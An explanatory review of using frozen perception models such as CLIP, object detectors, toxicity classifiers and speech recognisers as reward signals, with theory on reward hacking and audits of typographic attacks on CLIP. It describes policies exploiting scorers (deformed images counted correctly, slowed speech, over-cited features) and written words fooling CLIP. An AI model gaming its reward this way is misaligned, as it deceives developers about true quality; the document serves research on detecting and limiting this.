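# Frozen perception models as reward signals for more capable models

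## How a fixed model's score is used to train another model

Developers of image, text and speech generators usually finish a model's training by rewarding its better outputs. People can judge which outputs are better, but a training run may need tens of thousands of judgments, so developers often use a second neural network instead. An earlier project trained this network for a recognition task, such as matching captions to pictures, identifying objects in photographs, detecting abusive comments or transcribing speech. Its weights stay fixed while the generator trains.

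The model in training is the *policy*, and the pretrained network that rates its outputs is the *frozen scorer*. The policy receives a prompt, such as "three cats", and produces an output. The scorer takes that output, often together with the prompt, and returns a number. An update rule then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

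The score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the *true objective*, which is what people want from the output. Researchers usually estimate the true objective by asking people. Training can raise the proxy reward while the true objective falls or stays the same, which is called *reward hacking*. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) considers image generators especially prone to reward hacking because a picture, unlike a sum, has no correct answer to check it against.

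### What each scorer computes

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, an embedding, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Training on 400 million captioned images from the web pulled the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushed mismatched ones apart. The *CLIP score* measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The usual formula comes from Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*:

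$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

Here $c$ is the text embedding, $v$ is the image embedding, and the cosine is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Hessel and colleagues saw cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4, and the factor 2.5 stretches that range to run from 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.32 gives a score of 0.8. They built the measure to grade captions for a given picture, but people who train image generators hold the text fixed and grade the picture. Several other popular scorers build on CLIP. HPS and PickScore are versions of CLIP trained further on people's choices between images, and the LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network on top of CLIP's image embedding.

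An object detector returns a list of boxes for an image, each with a class name and a confidence value. To count cats, a program counts the boxes labeled "cat" whose confidence exceeds a threshold. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses such a detector to test image generators, and is also a common source of rewards.

A toxicity classifier maps text to a number between 0 and 1. The best known is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a rude or unreasonable comment that will probably make someone leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score, which looks like a probability, corresponds neither to severity nor to the share of annotators who would object. The model is also not quite frozen, because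 Jigsaw retrained it from time to time without version numbers, so the same sentence could score differently a year later. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service closes on December 31, 2026.

Developers can run their own classifier for training. Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a worked example, uses a downloadable hate-speech classifier. The reward is the classifier's raw output for the label "neutral", before conversion to a probability, because training ran more smoothly that way. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained their own classifier and added a second term to the reward for similarity in meaning to the original sentence. Rewriting tasks need a term like this because, without it, a non-toxic sentence would score well even if it had nothing to do with the original.

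Speech generators get their reward from a speech recogniser. The recogniser transcribes the synthetic speech, and a program counts the minimum number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the transcript into the intended text. Dividing that count by the length of the intended text gives the *character error rate* (CER). *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) converts the CER to a reward with the formula $1 - \tanh(3 \times \text{CER})$. A perfect transcript gives a reward of 1, a CER of 10 percent gives about 0.71, and a CER of 100 percent gives almost 0.

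### Two rewards that share the name IoU

Papers on "detector" or "box" rewards often report intersection over union (*IoU*), which measures how well two boxes coincide. *GeoViS* (2025) gives the standard definition, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two 10-by-10-pixel boxes are offset horizontally by 5 pixels, they share 50 square pixels and cover 150 in total, so their IoU is one third.

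The same formula is used in two different set-ups, and in one of them no frozen scorer helps compute the reward. In *UniVG-R1* (2025), the policy is a vision-language model that is given an image and a question and answers with the coordinates of a box. The reward is the IoU between that box and the box in an annotated dataset, typically drawn by a person. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) does the same with a policy of 4 billion parameters and adds a small bonus for well-formed answers. The annotation may be wrong, and overlap may be a poor measure of what users need, but the policy can't learn to exploit a scoring network's mistakes. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) scores boxes against annotations but uses a judging model to score the written answer.

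In the other set-up, the policy draws the image and a frozen detector then finds the boxes. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains an image generator this way, with rewards for the number, position and colour of the detected objects. Any count, position or overlap computed from those boxes carries the detector's errors. Only this kind of experiment can show what happens when a policy trains against a fixed perception model, and a paper that mentions an "IoU reward" may report either kind.

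### Why developers use frozen scorers

Small fixed models are used as scorers mostly because they are fast. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports timings for several scorers on one data-centre GPU. CLIPScore took 14 milliseconds per image and the aesthetic predictor 19, while a vision-language judge with 7 billion parameters took 500 and needed more than nine times the memory. Generating the image took 800 milliseconds, so either small scorer adds less than 3% to the time per image, while the large judge adds more than 60%. One reinforcement-learning run on the aesthetic predictor used 50,000 scores, which would take about sixteen minutes to compute at 19 milliseconds each. Nobody could collect 50,000 human ratings that quickly, or collect a new set for every change of settings.

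Using a frozen scorer also saves developers from collecting new labels. Liu, Hu and colleagues needed only 4,000 sentences of text to train their speech models, whereas the usual alternative would have required pairs of recordings with the preferred one marked. Yu and colleagues add that labelling toxic text by hand is both expensive and ethically sensitive. But the scorer itself was trained on existing labels, such as web captions or old annotations, and the reward misses whatever those labels left out.

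Typical pairings look like this:

| Study | Policy | Frozen scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Language models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters | Hate-speech classifier built on RoBERTa, a 2019 text model |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), both from 2024 | Toxicity classifier built on BERT, a 2018 text model |
| Riise and colleagues | Infinity, a 2024 image generator (2 billion) | CLIPScore, from 2021 |
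| Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* | Japanese speech generator (0.5 billion) | Whisper large-v3-turbo, a 2024 recogniser (about 0.8 billion) |

The version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used has an 86-million-parameter image network, so an image generator can easily be twenty times the size of its scorer. In the Japanese speech study, the scorer is larger than the model it scores, so "weaker scorer" is a loose phrase. The scorer needs to distinguish better outputs from worse ones, and its parameter count is only a rough guide to whether it can.

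Old scorers remain in use. *ProxySearch* (November 2026) selects images with CLIP, a 2023 preference model and GenEval's detector. *M5-TTS* (November 2026) trains a speech generator with feedback from character errors.

### Three ways a score steers a policy

Reinforcement learning needs nothing from the scorer except the number. The version most common in recent work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or *GRPO*, which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts, first appeared in a paper on mathematical reasoning, DeepSeekMath. The policy produces a group of $G$ outputs from the same prompt, often 8 or 16 of them, and the scorer gives each a reward $r_i$. Each output's *advantage* is its reward relative to the group:

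$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of each update keeps training stable. Most versions also add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the *reference model*, a copy of the policy from before reward training.

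A faster method passes gradients back through the scorer. If the scorer is a smooth function of the image, a computer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score, and then how a small change to each of the generator's weights would. Clark, Vicol and colleagues used this method in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) to raise aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning did. The method does not work directly on a count of boxes or an edit distance, because these jump from one whole number to the next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that developers must first train a smooth approximation of such rewards.

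The gradients also lead the generator directly to outputs that exploit the scorer's weaknesses. Clark and colleagues used the same procedure to make adversarial examples on purpose. When they trained for a long time on the aesthetic score, the generator collapsed into producing nearly the same image every time. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier conjecture that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking for this reason. This is plausible, but a method that raises the reward 200 times faster will also start reward hacking sooner, so a fair comparison would have to match the runs by reward reached.

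*Best-of-n* selection doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy produces $n$ outputs and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Selecting for one score can still lower another. When Riise and colleagues chose the best of 390 images by CLIPScore, that score rose from 0.71 to 0.80, but the aesthetic score fell from 6.06 to 5.83. Choosing by aesthetic score instead raised it to 7.19 and lowered CLIPScore to 0.67. The expected best score rose with the logarithm of $n$, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of images. Selection is also limited to what the policy already produces, whereas training can change what it produces.

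### A worked example

Suppose the prompt asks for three cats and the policy draws four images. Liu, Liu and colleagues use the counting reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N - 3|}{3}$$

where $N$ is the number of cats that the detector reports. GenEval's own score is all or nothing, and this graded version gives partial credit for near misses.

| Image | Detected cats | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
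| A | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 2 | 0.67 | −0.3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| D | 5 | 0.33 | −1.5 |

The mean reward is 0.75. The standard deviation is about 0.28 when the variance is calculated by dividing by the number of images, as in *Klear-Reasoner*'s (2025) statement of GRPO. The update favours A and C equally, discourages B a little and discourages D strongly.

Now suppose that the cats in C have five legs or share a torso, and the detector still counts three. C then gets the same reward as A. This case is realistic. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one deformed picture for the same prompt, and scored them with Grounding DINO, a different detector from GenEval's. It gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, scored the clean one higher in 46, and scored the deformed one higher in 13.

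An image's advantage also depends on the other images in its group. If the other three pictures each show two well-drawn cats, the picture of three deformed cats is the only one with the right count. Its advantage is about 1.7, and each of the others gets about −0.6. If the detector finds three cats in all four pictures, every advantage is zero, and the count doesn't push the policy toward the well-drawn ones.

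Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the absolute size of the differences, which matters more for CLIP than for counting. CLIP scores of 0.8100, 0.8067, 0.8100 and 0.8033 would produce the same four advantages as the cat counts did, so a difference that may be pure noise in the scorer can change the policy as much as the difference between three cats and five.

### Three failure modes and how to recognise them

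*Adversarial exploitation* means that training leads the policy to outputs that the scorer mistakenly rates highly. In the cat example, images with deformed cats might make up a tenth of the three-cat images before training and more than half afterwards. Two signs together are evidence of exploitation: the proxy reward rises while human ratings of the same outputs fall, and a flaw that was rare in the reference model's outputs becomes common. Human panels are expensive, so researchers often use a *held-out judge*, another model that plays no part in training, though it helps only if its errors differ from the scorer's.

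A speech generator can hack a recogniser's reward without causing a transcription error. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) notes that generators trained with this reward tend to slow down, because slow speech is easier to transcribe, and adds a reward for normal duration to prevent it. The slow speech can be transcribed correctly and still sound worse, and only listeners can tell how much worse.

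An *inherited blind spot* is a defect that the policy keeps or acquires because the scorer does not detect it or has the same defect. For example, deformed trios might remain a tenth of the three-cat images while the counting reward climbs. To show one, a researcher needs to measure the defect separately before and after training, and ideally to do a second run with a scorer that detects it. Zhu and colleagues ran that comparison on Japanese speech. Japanese characters often have several readings, and an ordinary recogniser may write down the intended word even when the voice misreads it. They trained one policy on the ordinary transcript and another on a transcript in kana, the phonetic script, where a misreading shows. The two policies ended with nearly equal ordinary error rates, 4.10 and 4.15 percent, but errors in the readings fell from 10.8 to 9.7 percent with the first and to 7.2 percent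 with the second. An independent recogniser ranked them the same way, which makes it unlikely that the second policy had merely adapted to its own scorer.

A *capability ceiling* is a limit on how much the policy can improve, set by which differences the scorer can detect. Here the detector finds three cats in every image, so all advantages are zero, even though people clearly prefer some of the images to others. A plateau in human ratings is weak evidence of a ceiling, since the policy may have reached the limit of its own ability or the KL penalty may be limiting it. The evidence is much stronger if switching to a finer scorer, with the same policy and training budget, makes the ratings rise again.

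The speech experiments of Liu, Hu and colleagues come close to that test. Most of their synthetic utterances already received the full reward for character error rate (CER), so that reward could not rank them. They then added the probability that the same recogniser assigned to the correct text. With both measures, listeners' ratings of naturalness in English averaged 4.43 out of 5, against 4.26 with CER alone. The recogniser's output contained useful information that CER left out, so at least part of the limit came from how the developers turned that output into a reward.

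## Theory: when optimising a fixed score should fail

The damage from a scorer's errors depends on how often the policy produces the mis-scored outputs, how far the scorer overrates them, and how strongly training optimises the score. The mathematics of reward hacking relates these quantities. It can be used to work out which kinds of error should matter most, but not how many errors a given scorer makes.

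### What makes a score hackable

Write $J(\pi, R)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under a reward function $R$. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward $\tilde R$ and a true reward $R$ *hackable* if some pair of policies satisfies

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) < J(\pi', \tilde R) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi, R) > J(\pi', R)$$

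Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that the owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a plan that scores higher than another never cleans fewer rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

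Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may choose at random among actions, as neural generators do, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. Nearly every useful scorer is therefore hackable under this definition, so it can't separate good scorers from bad ones.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tie the definition to a starting point. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive the way people do. Training on it produced cars that blocked the on-ramps, so that the highway flowed freely and the cars behind them never arrived. He, Ye and colleagues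 (2025), in *GARDO*, adopt this definition for image generators, with the reference model as the base policy:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad\text{for some}\quad \pi \in \arg\max_\pi J(\pi, \tilde R)$$

This is a lenient standard. A training run that gains ten points of true quality and then loses eight doesn't count as reward hacking, although its developers would have wanted to stop earlier.

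### What the KL penalty permits

With a KL penalty, training maximises the average proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The divergence measures how much more likely the policy makes its outputs than the reference model did, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over those outputs. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. The best possible policy for this objective has a known form:

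$$p^*(x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\; e^{\tilde R(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to control theory in the 2000s. Dividing the expression for one output by the expression for another removes $Z$ and gives the odds between them:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{d/\beta}$$

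The old odds are those under the reference model, and $d$ is the first output's proxy reward minus the second's. Suppose the reference model produces one image that fools the scorer for every 10,000 good ones, and the scorer gives the fooling image 3 points more. At $\beta = 0.5$, the exponential is $e^{6}$, about 403, and the odds of a fooling image rise from 0.0001 to about 0.04. At $\beta = 0.3$, it is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the odds rise to 2.2. This modest loosening of the penalty increases the share of fooling images from about 4 percent to more than two thirds of the output.

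Rarity gives little protection because the reward advantage an exploit needs grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. The exploit becomes more likely than the good images once its reward advantage exceeds $\beta \ln(10{,}000)$, or about $9.2\beta$. If it were a hundred times rarer, the threshold would be about $13.8\beta$, only 50% higher. Under strong optimisation, a scorer's largest overestimates therefore matter more than its average error, even if those overestimates are very rare.

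He and colleagues trained with $\beta$ at 0, 0.01 and 0.04. For a reward between 0 and 1, the one-in-10,000 exploit needs an advantage of about 0.37 at $\beta = 0.04$ and about 0.09 at $\beta = 0.01$. With no penalty, any advantage is enough. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which lowers these thresholds because it has roughly the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by that standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.28, as in the cat example, would make a $\beta$ of 0.04 act like 0.011.

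The same formula produces overoptimisation, in which true quality first improves and then falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a generator with three possible outputs. Two are common, with true quality 0.9 and 0.6 and scores of 0.62 and 0.48. The remaining one appears 2 percent of the time and has a quality of 0.4, but a spurious feature lifts its score to 0.64. Across the generator's ordinary outputs, score and quality have a correlation of about 0.88, which would satisfy most people who tested the scorer. Applying the formula to these numbers gives:

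| $\beta$ | Share of the bad output | Mean score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Most of the gain in score comes while quality is improving. The score rises by only 0.02 as quality collapses, so someone watching the reward curve would hardly notice the collapse.

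Equal scores cause a different problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer as a lossy compression that gives the same number to outputs of different quality. When two outputs score the same, the exponential equals 1 and their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. This is why the deformed trios in the cat example could remain a tenth of the three-cat images. But if training raises three-cat images from 30 to 90 percent of all images, deformed trios rise from 3 to 9 percent. If every output scores the same, the optimal policy is the reference model itself, which is the extreme case of a capability ceiling.

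This analysis describes the optimum, which training may not reach. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the policy samples, and a run that scores 50,000 images would sample a one-in-10,000 exploit about five times. Methods that pass gradients through the scorer can move towards an exploit without sampling it first. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that with pass-or-fail rewards and a small $\beta$, language models tend to miss the optimum by collapsing onto a few passing outputs, because this is easier to learn than the full optimal distribution. The share of deformed trios could then change from a tenth to none or all.

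### Noise, extrapolation and adversarial error

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several mechanisms behind it, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. Three kinds of scorer error matter most here.

Chance errors make a selected output look better than it is, because the winner among many candidates is likely to have had a lucky score. Selection still helps, but less than it would with a perfect scorer. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a proxy whose correlation with the truth is $\rho$ gives about a fraction $\rho$ of the gain from a perfect scorer. In a simulation with $\rho = 0.5$, picking the best of 4,096 candidates gave 50.2 percent of that gain. But a frozen network makes the same error on the same image every time, so its errors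 behave like noise only if the policy can't learn a pattern in them.

Extrapolation errors arise when training moves the policy to outputs unlike anything in the scorer's training data. The blocked on-ramps are an example, because human drivers almost never stop there indefinitely, so the correlation between speed and short commutes had never been tested in that case. The scorer can err in either direction, but underrating unfamiliar outputs would only hold the policy back.

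When the error is adversarial, the search itself finds the overestimates. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for the field, warned that learned reward functions may be vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples. A reward over a space with many dimensions may be open to hacking if it is pathologically high along even one of them. The paper also described the imbalance between a potentially powerful agent and a reward function that is a "static object" and cannot respond. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) repeated the warning about adversarial inputs. It held that better reward models could solve the problem in principle, but left open whether they would in practice.

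*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial" more narrowly, for a policy that actively manipulates its scorer. It describes its models as too weak to do this and warns that its results might not extend to stronger ones. Ordinary updates toward higher scores can lead an image generator to a scorer's mistakes even if the generator has no such ability.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested several kinds of error in a setting where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A language model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked a request, by citing the features that mattered. Training on the exact reward for 150 steps raised the score of its explanations from 0.731 to an average of 0.871.

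The researchers then trained the model against deliberately degraded scorers. One checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision, so it couldn't penalise unnecessary ones. The model learned to cite far too many features, in one case eight when three were enough. The proxy reward reached 0.940, while the true reward fell to 0.667. A scorer that checked only the words "allow" or "block" gave full marks almost immediately and provided no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps. A scorer that confused a few related features did no harm, since it still ranked most explanations correctly. Random scoring errors reduced the gains.

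These results match the theory well. The policy exploited the scorer when it could reach outputs that the scorer overestimated, and it stopped learning when scores were tied. Replications found the same pattern but different amounts of damage. The degraded scorers were also mostly simple programs with one known fault each, whereas a network such as CLIP has many unknown faults.

### When a small divergence is no protection

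Developers use the KL penalty partly to keep the policy where the scorer is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when this works. They write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the output's true value and $X$ is the scorer's error. Whether the penalty works depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$ as $x$ grows. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

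If the reference model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any mean reward, however high, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. For example, if a reference output has a $1/t^3$ chance of scoring above $t$, the reference model scores above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A policy that scores above 1,000 once in 100 outputs raises its mean reward by about 15 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that scores above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 outputs gains the same 15 points at a divergence of about 0.0003. If the extreme scores come from scoring errors, almost all of this policy's outputs are the same quality as before, and the entire gain is false.

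Even when a KL penalty keeps a policy close to the reference model, the policy's high reward may not reflect true value. The theorem holds however error and true value are related, but it does not show that training will find a policy whose high reward is misleading. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that reward and divergence both grow during ordinary training, which may still produce real improvement.

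They also prove that weakening the penalty raises true value without bound if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. The independence assumption is doubtful. In one of their counterexamples, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but they occur only on outputs of middling quality. The highest scores then come mostly from mediocre outputs with large errors, so selecting for them yields no true gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that whether extreme optimisation is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the score and true value.

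To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two language reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed, and the adversarial text they found raised the reward only slightly, at a very high KL divergence. But other researchers have measured overoptimisation in reward models, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models depend on true value.

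Many scores used as rewards for generators have a maximum, such as 2.5 for CLIPScore and 1 for the counting and transcription rewards. A bounded reward cannot produce the catastrophic case, but ordinary exploitation is still possible. At $\beta = 0.04$, an advantage of 0.5 multiplies an exploit's odds by about 270,000. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already noted that capping rewards cannot stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt.

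*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies the simplest bounded reward, a verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 60 percent of answers at first, with 10 percent of those wrong, and later accepts 80 percent, with 40 percent of those wrong. The reward has risen by 20 points, but the share of correct answers has fallen from 54 to 48 percent. Moya and colleagues prove that this decline can't be detected from the training record alone, because the record would be the same if every accepted answer were correct. A KL penalty uses only the policy and the verifier, so it can't guarantee fewer errors with no loss of correct answers. That guarantee requires outside information about correctness.

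Other penalties allow stronger statements. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that one based on Rényi divergence rules out unbounded reward inflation for a broad class of heavy tails. Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, which charges much more for outputs that were very unlikely under the base policy. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations. They prove that

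$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

For a proxy gain of 1 at a $\chi^2$ of 1.2, the true gain is at least 0.58 when $r = 0.9$. When $r = 0.3$, the lower bound is negative, so it no longer guarantees any true gain. This is one of the few results that directly link a scorer's quality to how much training it can support.

### Why a weaker scorer might be enough

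Many tasks are easier to check than to do. An object detector, for example, can count cats without being able to draw one. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three language models graded their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and each was more accurate at judging steps than at writing them. The paper concludes that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the best generators.

The advantage isn't universal. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that verifiers catch a smaller share of wrong answers when stronger models write them. The gap between strong and weak verifiers also narrowed, but only because both missed more errors. For factual questions, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that checking beats producing only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training, and it cites other work in which producing beats checking. These comparisons all concern text, and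 they provide little evidence about outputs that training has selected for passing the check, which are the outputs a frozen scorer must score.

A second defence of weak scorers is that they only have to rank what the policy actually produces. A toxicity classifier that fails on medieval insults does no damage if the policy never writes any. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, provide evidence that performance on the policy's own outputs is what counts. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. The reward models differed in the data on which the team had trained them:

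| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on a standard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on the standard dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy here is the share of output pairs that the scorer ranks correctly. Reward models that were accurate on the standard dataset but not on the policy's outputs trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. A test on ready-made examples can therefore favour a scorer that is worse for training.

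The policy learned more slowly from the reward model with the perfect ranking than from less accurate ones. Razin and colleagues explain this with *reward variance*, which measures how widely the scores of the policy's likely outputs spread. If these outputs all score nearly the same, the gradient is close to zero. The minimum time for a given improvement grows as the variance to the power $-1/3$, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles this lower bound. After one pass through the data, the correlation with the true gain was 0.83 for variance and −0.51 for accuracy on the standard dataset. The second correlation is negative partly because the researchers deliberately included an accurate reward model whose scores varied little.

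For the first couple of passes, a proxy worked better than the stand-in for human judgment. With longer training, the proxy's true gains levelled off sooner, and hacking could then reverse them. Accuracy matters more as training continues, and for best-of-n selection a perfectly accurate scorer is always optimal. Variance depends on the policy, so the best scorer for one model may be poor for another. This weakens the defence based on the policy's own outputs, because training changes those outputs while the scorer stays the same.

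### Predictions about weaker scorers

None of these formulas contains a scorer's size or age. A weaker scorer should cause more hacking if its additional mistakes are overestimates of outputs that the policy can learn to produce. If it is only noisier, it should produce smaller gains, and if it gives more ties, more defects should survive training. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, propose that scorers which predict human choices poorly are easier to hack. They classify CLIP as weak because it picked the image people preferred in 60.3 percent of pairs, against 72.9 to 88.5 percent for three other scorers. Their hypothesis is plausible, but lower accuracy need not mean more hacking, because accuracy counts mistakes without regard to their size or direction.

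The theory makes more definite predictions about what failure should look like. Exploitation should set in quickly once the penalty falls below a threshold, as it does between $\beta = 0.5$ and $0.3$ in the worked example. A defect that the scorer can't detect should stay about as common as before among outputs with the same score, unless the policy collapses onto a few of them.

Whether a more capable policy makes matters worse is an open question. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests that a reward-checking agent should be more powerful than the agent it checks. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for a very general kind of agent, that a proxy built from limited information leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, though a sufficiently constrained agent can do good with a suitable proxy. But a better image generator starts out producing fewer bad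 images. If it makes a given exploit a hundred times rarer, that exploit needs a 50% larger reward advantage to take over. A stronger policy may also find exploits that a weaker one could never produce, and no theorem establishes which effect is larger.

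## Tests of the scorers alone: what CLIP and toxicity classifiers get wrong

Researchers audit a frozen scorer by giving it examples whose correct ranking they already know and counting its errors, without training a policy against it. Audits of CLIP have mostly tested how it handles words written inside pictures and word order in captions. Audits of text scorers have tested for bias against dialects and social groups.

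### Written words that override the picture

A word written in an image can determine how CLIP classifies it. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) discovered this while studying individual units inside a CLIP model, as reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. One unit responded both to pictures of piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the researchers made the model classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this unit. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an apple that the model classified as an iPod because of a handwritten note saying "iPod". OpenAI named these manipulations *typographic attacks*. The demonstrations used a single model and gave no general error rate.

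*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a written word in a photograph lowers the accuracy of image-text models. Nine contributors wrote words on sticky notes and photographed each note beside an unrelated object, producing 1,162 images of 660 kinds of object. The researchers also made two edited versions of each photograph, one with the note blanked out and one with the word in a printed font. Each model compared an image with two labels, the object and the written word, and the label with the higher cosine similarity to the image counted as the model's answer. Across 99 models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with the handwritten word and 36 with the printed one.

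| Model and training data | Blank note | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 pixels), OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o, a general-purpose chatbot model | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

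The first row is the version of CLIP used in the original CLIPScore. Guessing would be right half the time. The second model was right 33.9 percent of the time, so it picked the written word about twice as often as the object.

The 26-point average includes some models that were unaffected because they were weak. Several models trained on small datasets scored between 73 and 77 percent whether or not a word was visible, presumably because they had never learned to recognise writing. Among models that recognise objects well, size made no noticeable difference. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for five sizes of CLIP trained on the same data. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with misleading labels, the smallest model classified 56.3 percent of objects correctly, the second largest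 50.3 percent and the largest 61.0 percent.

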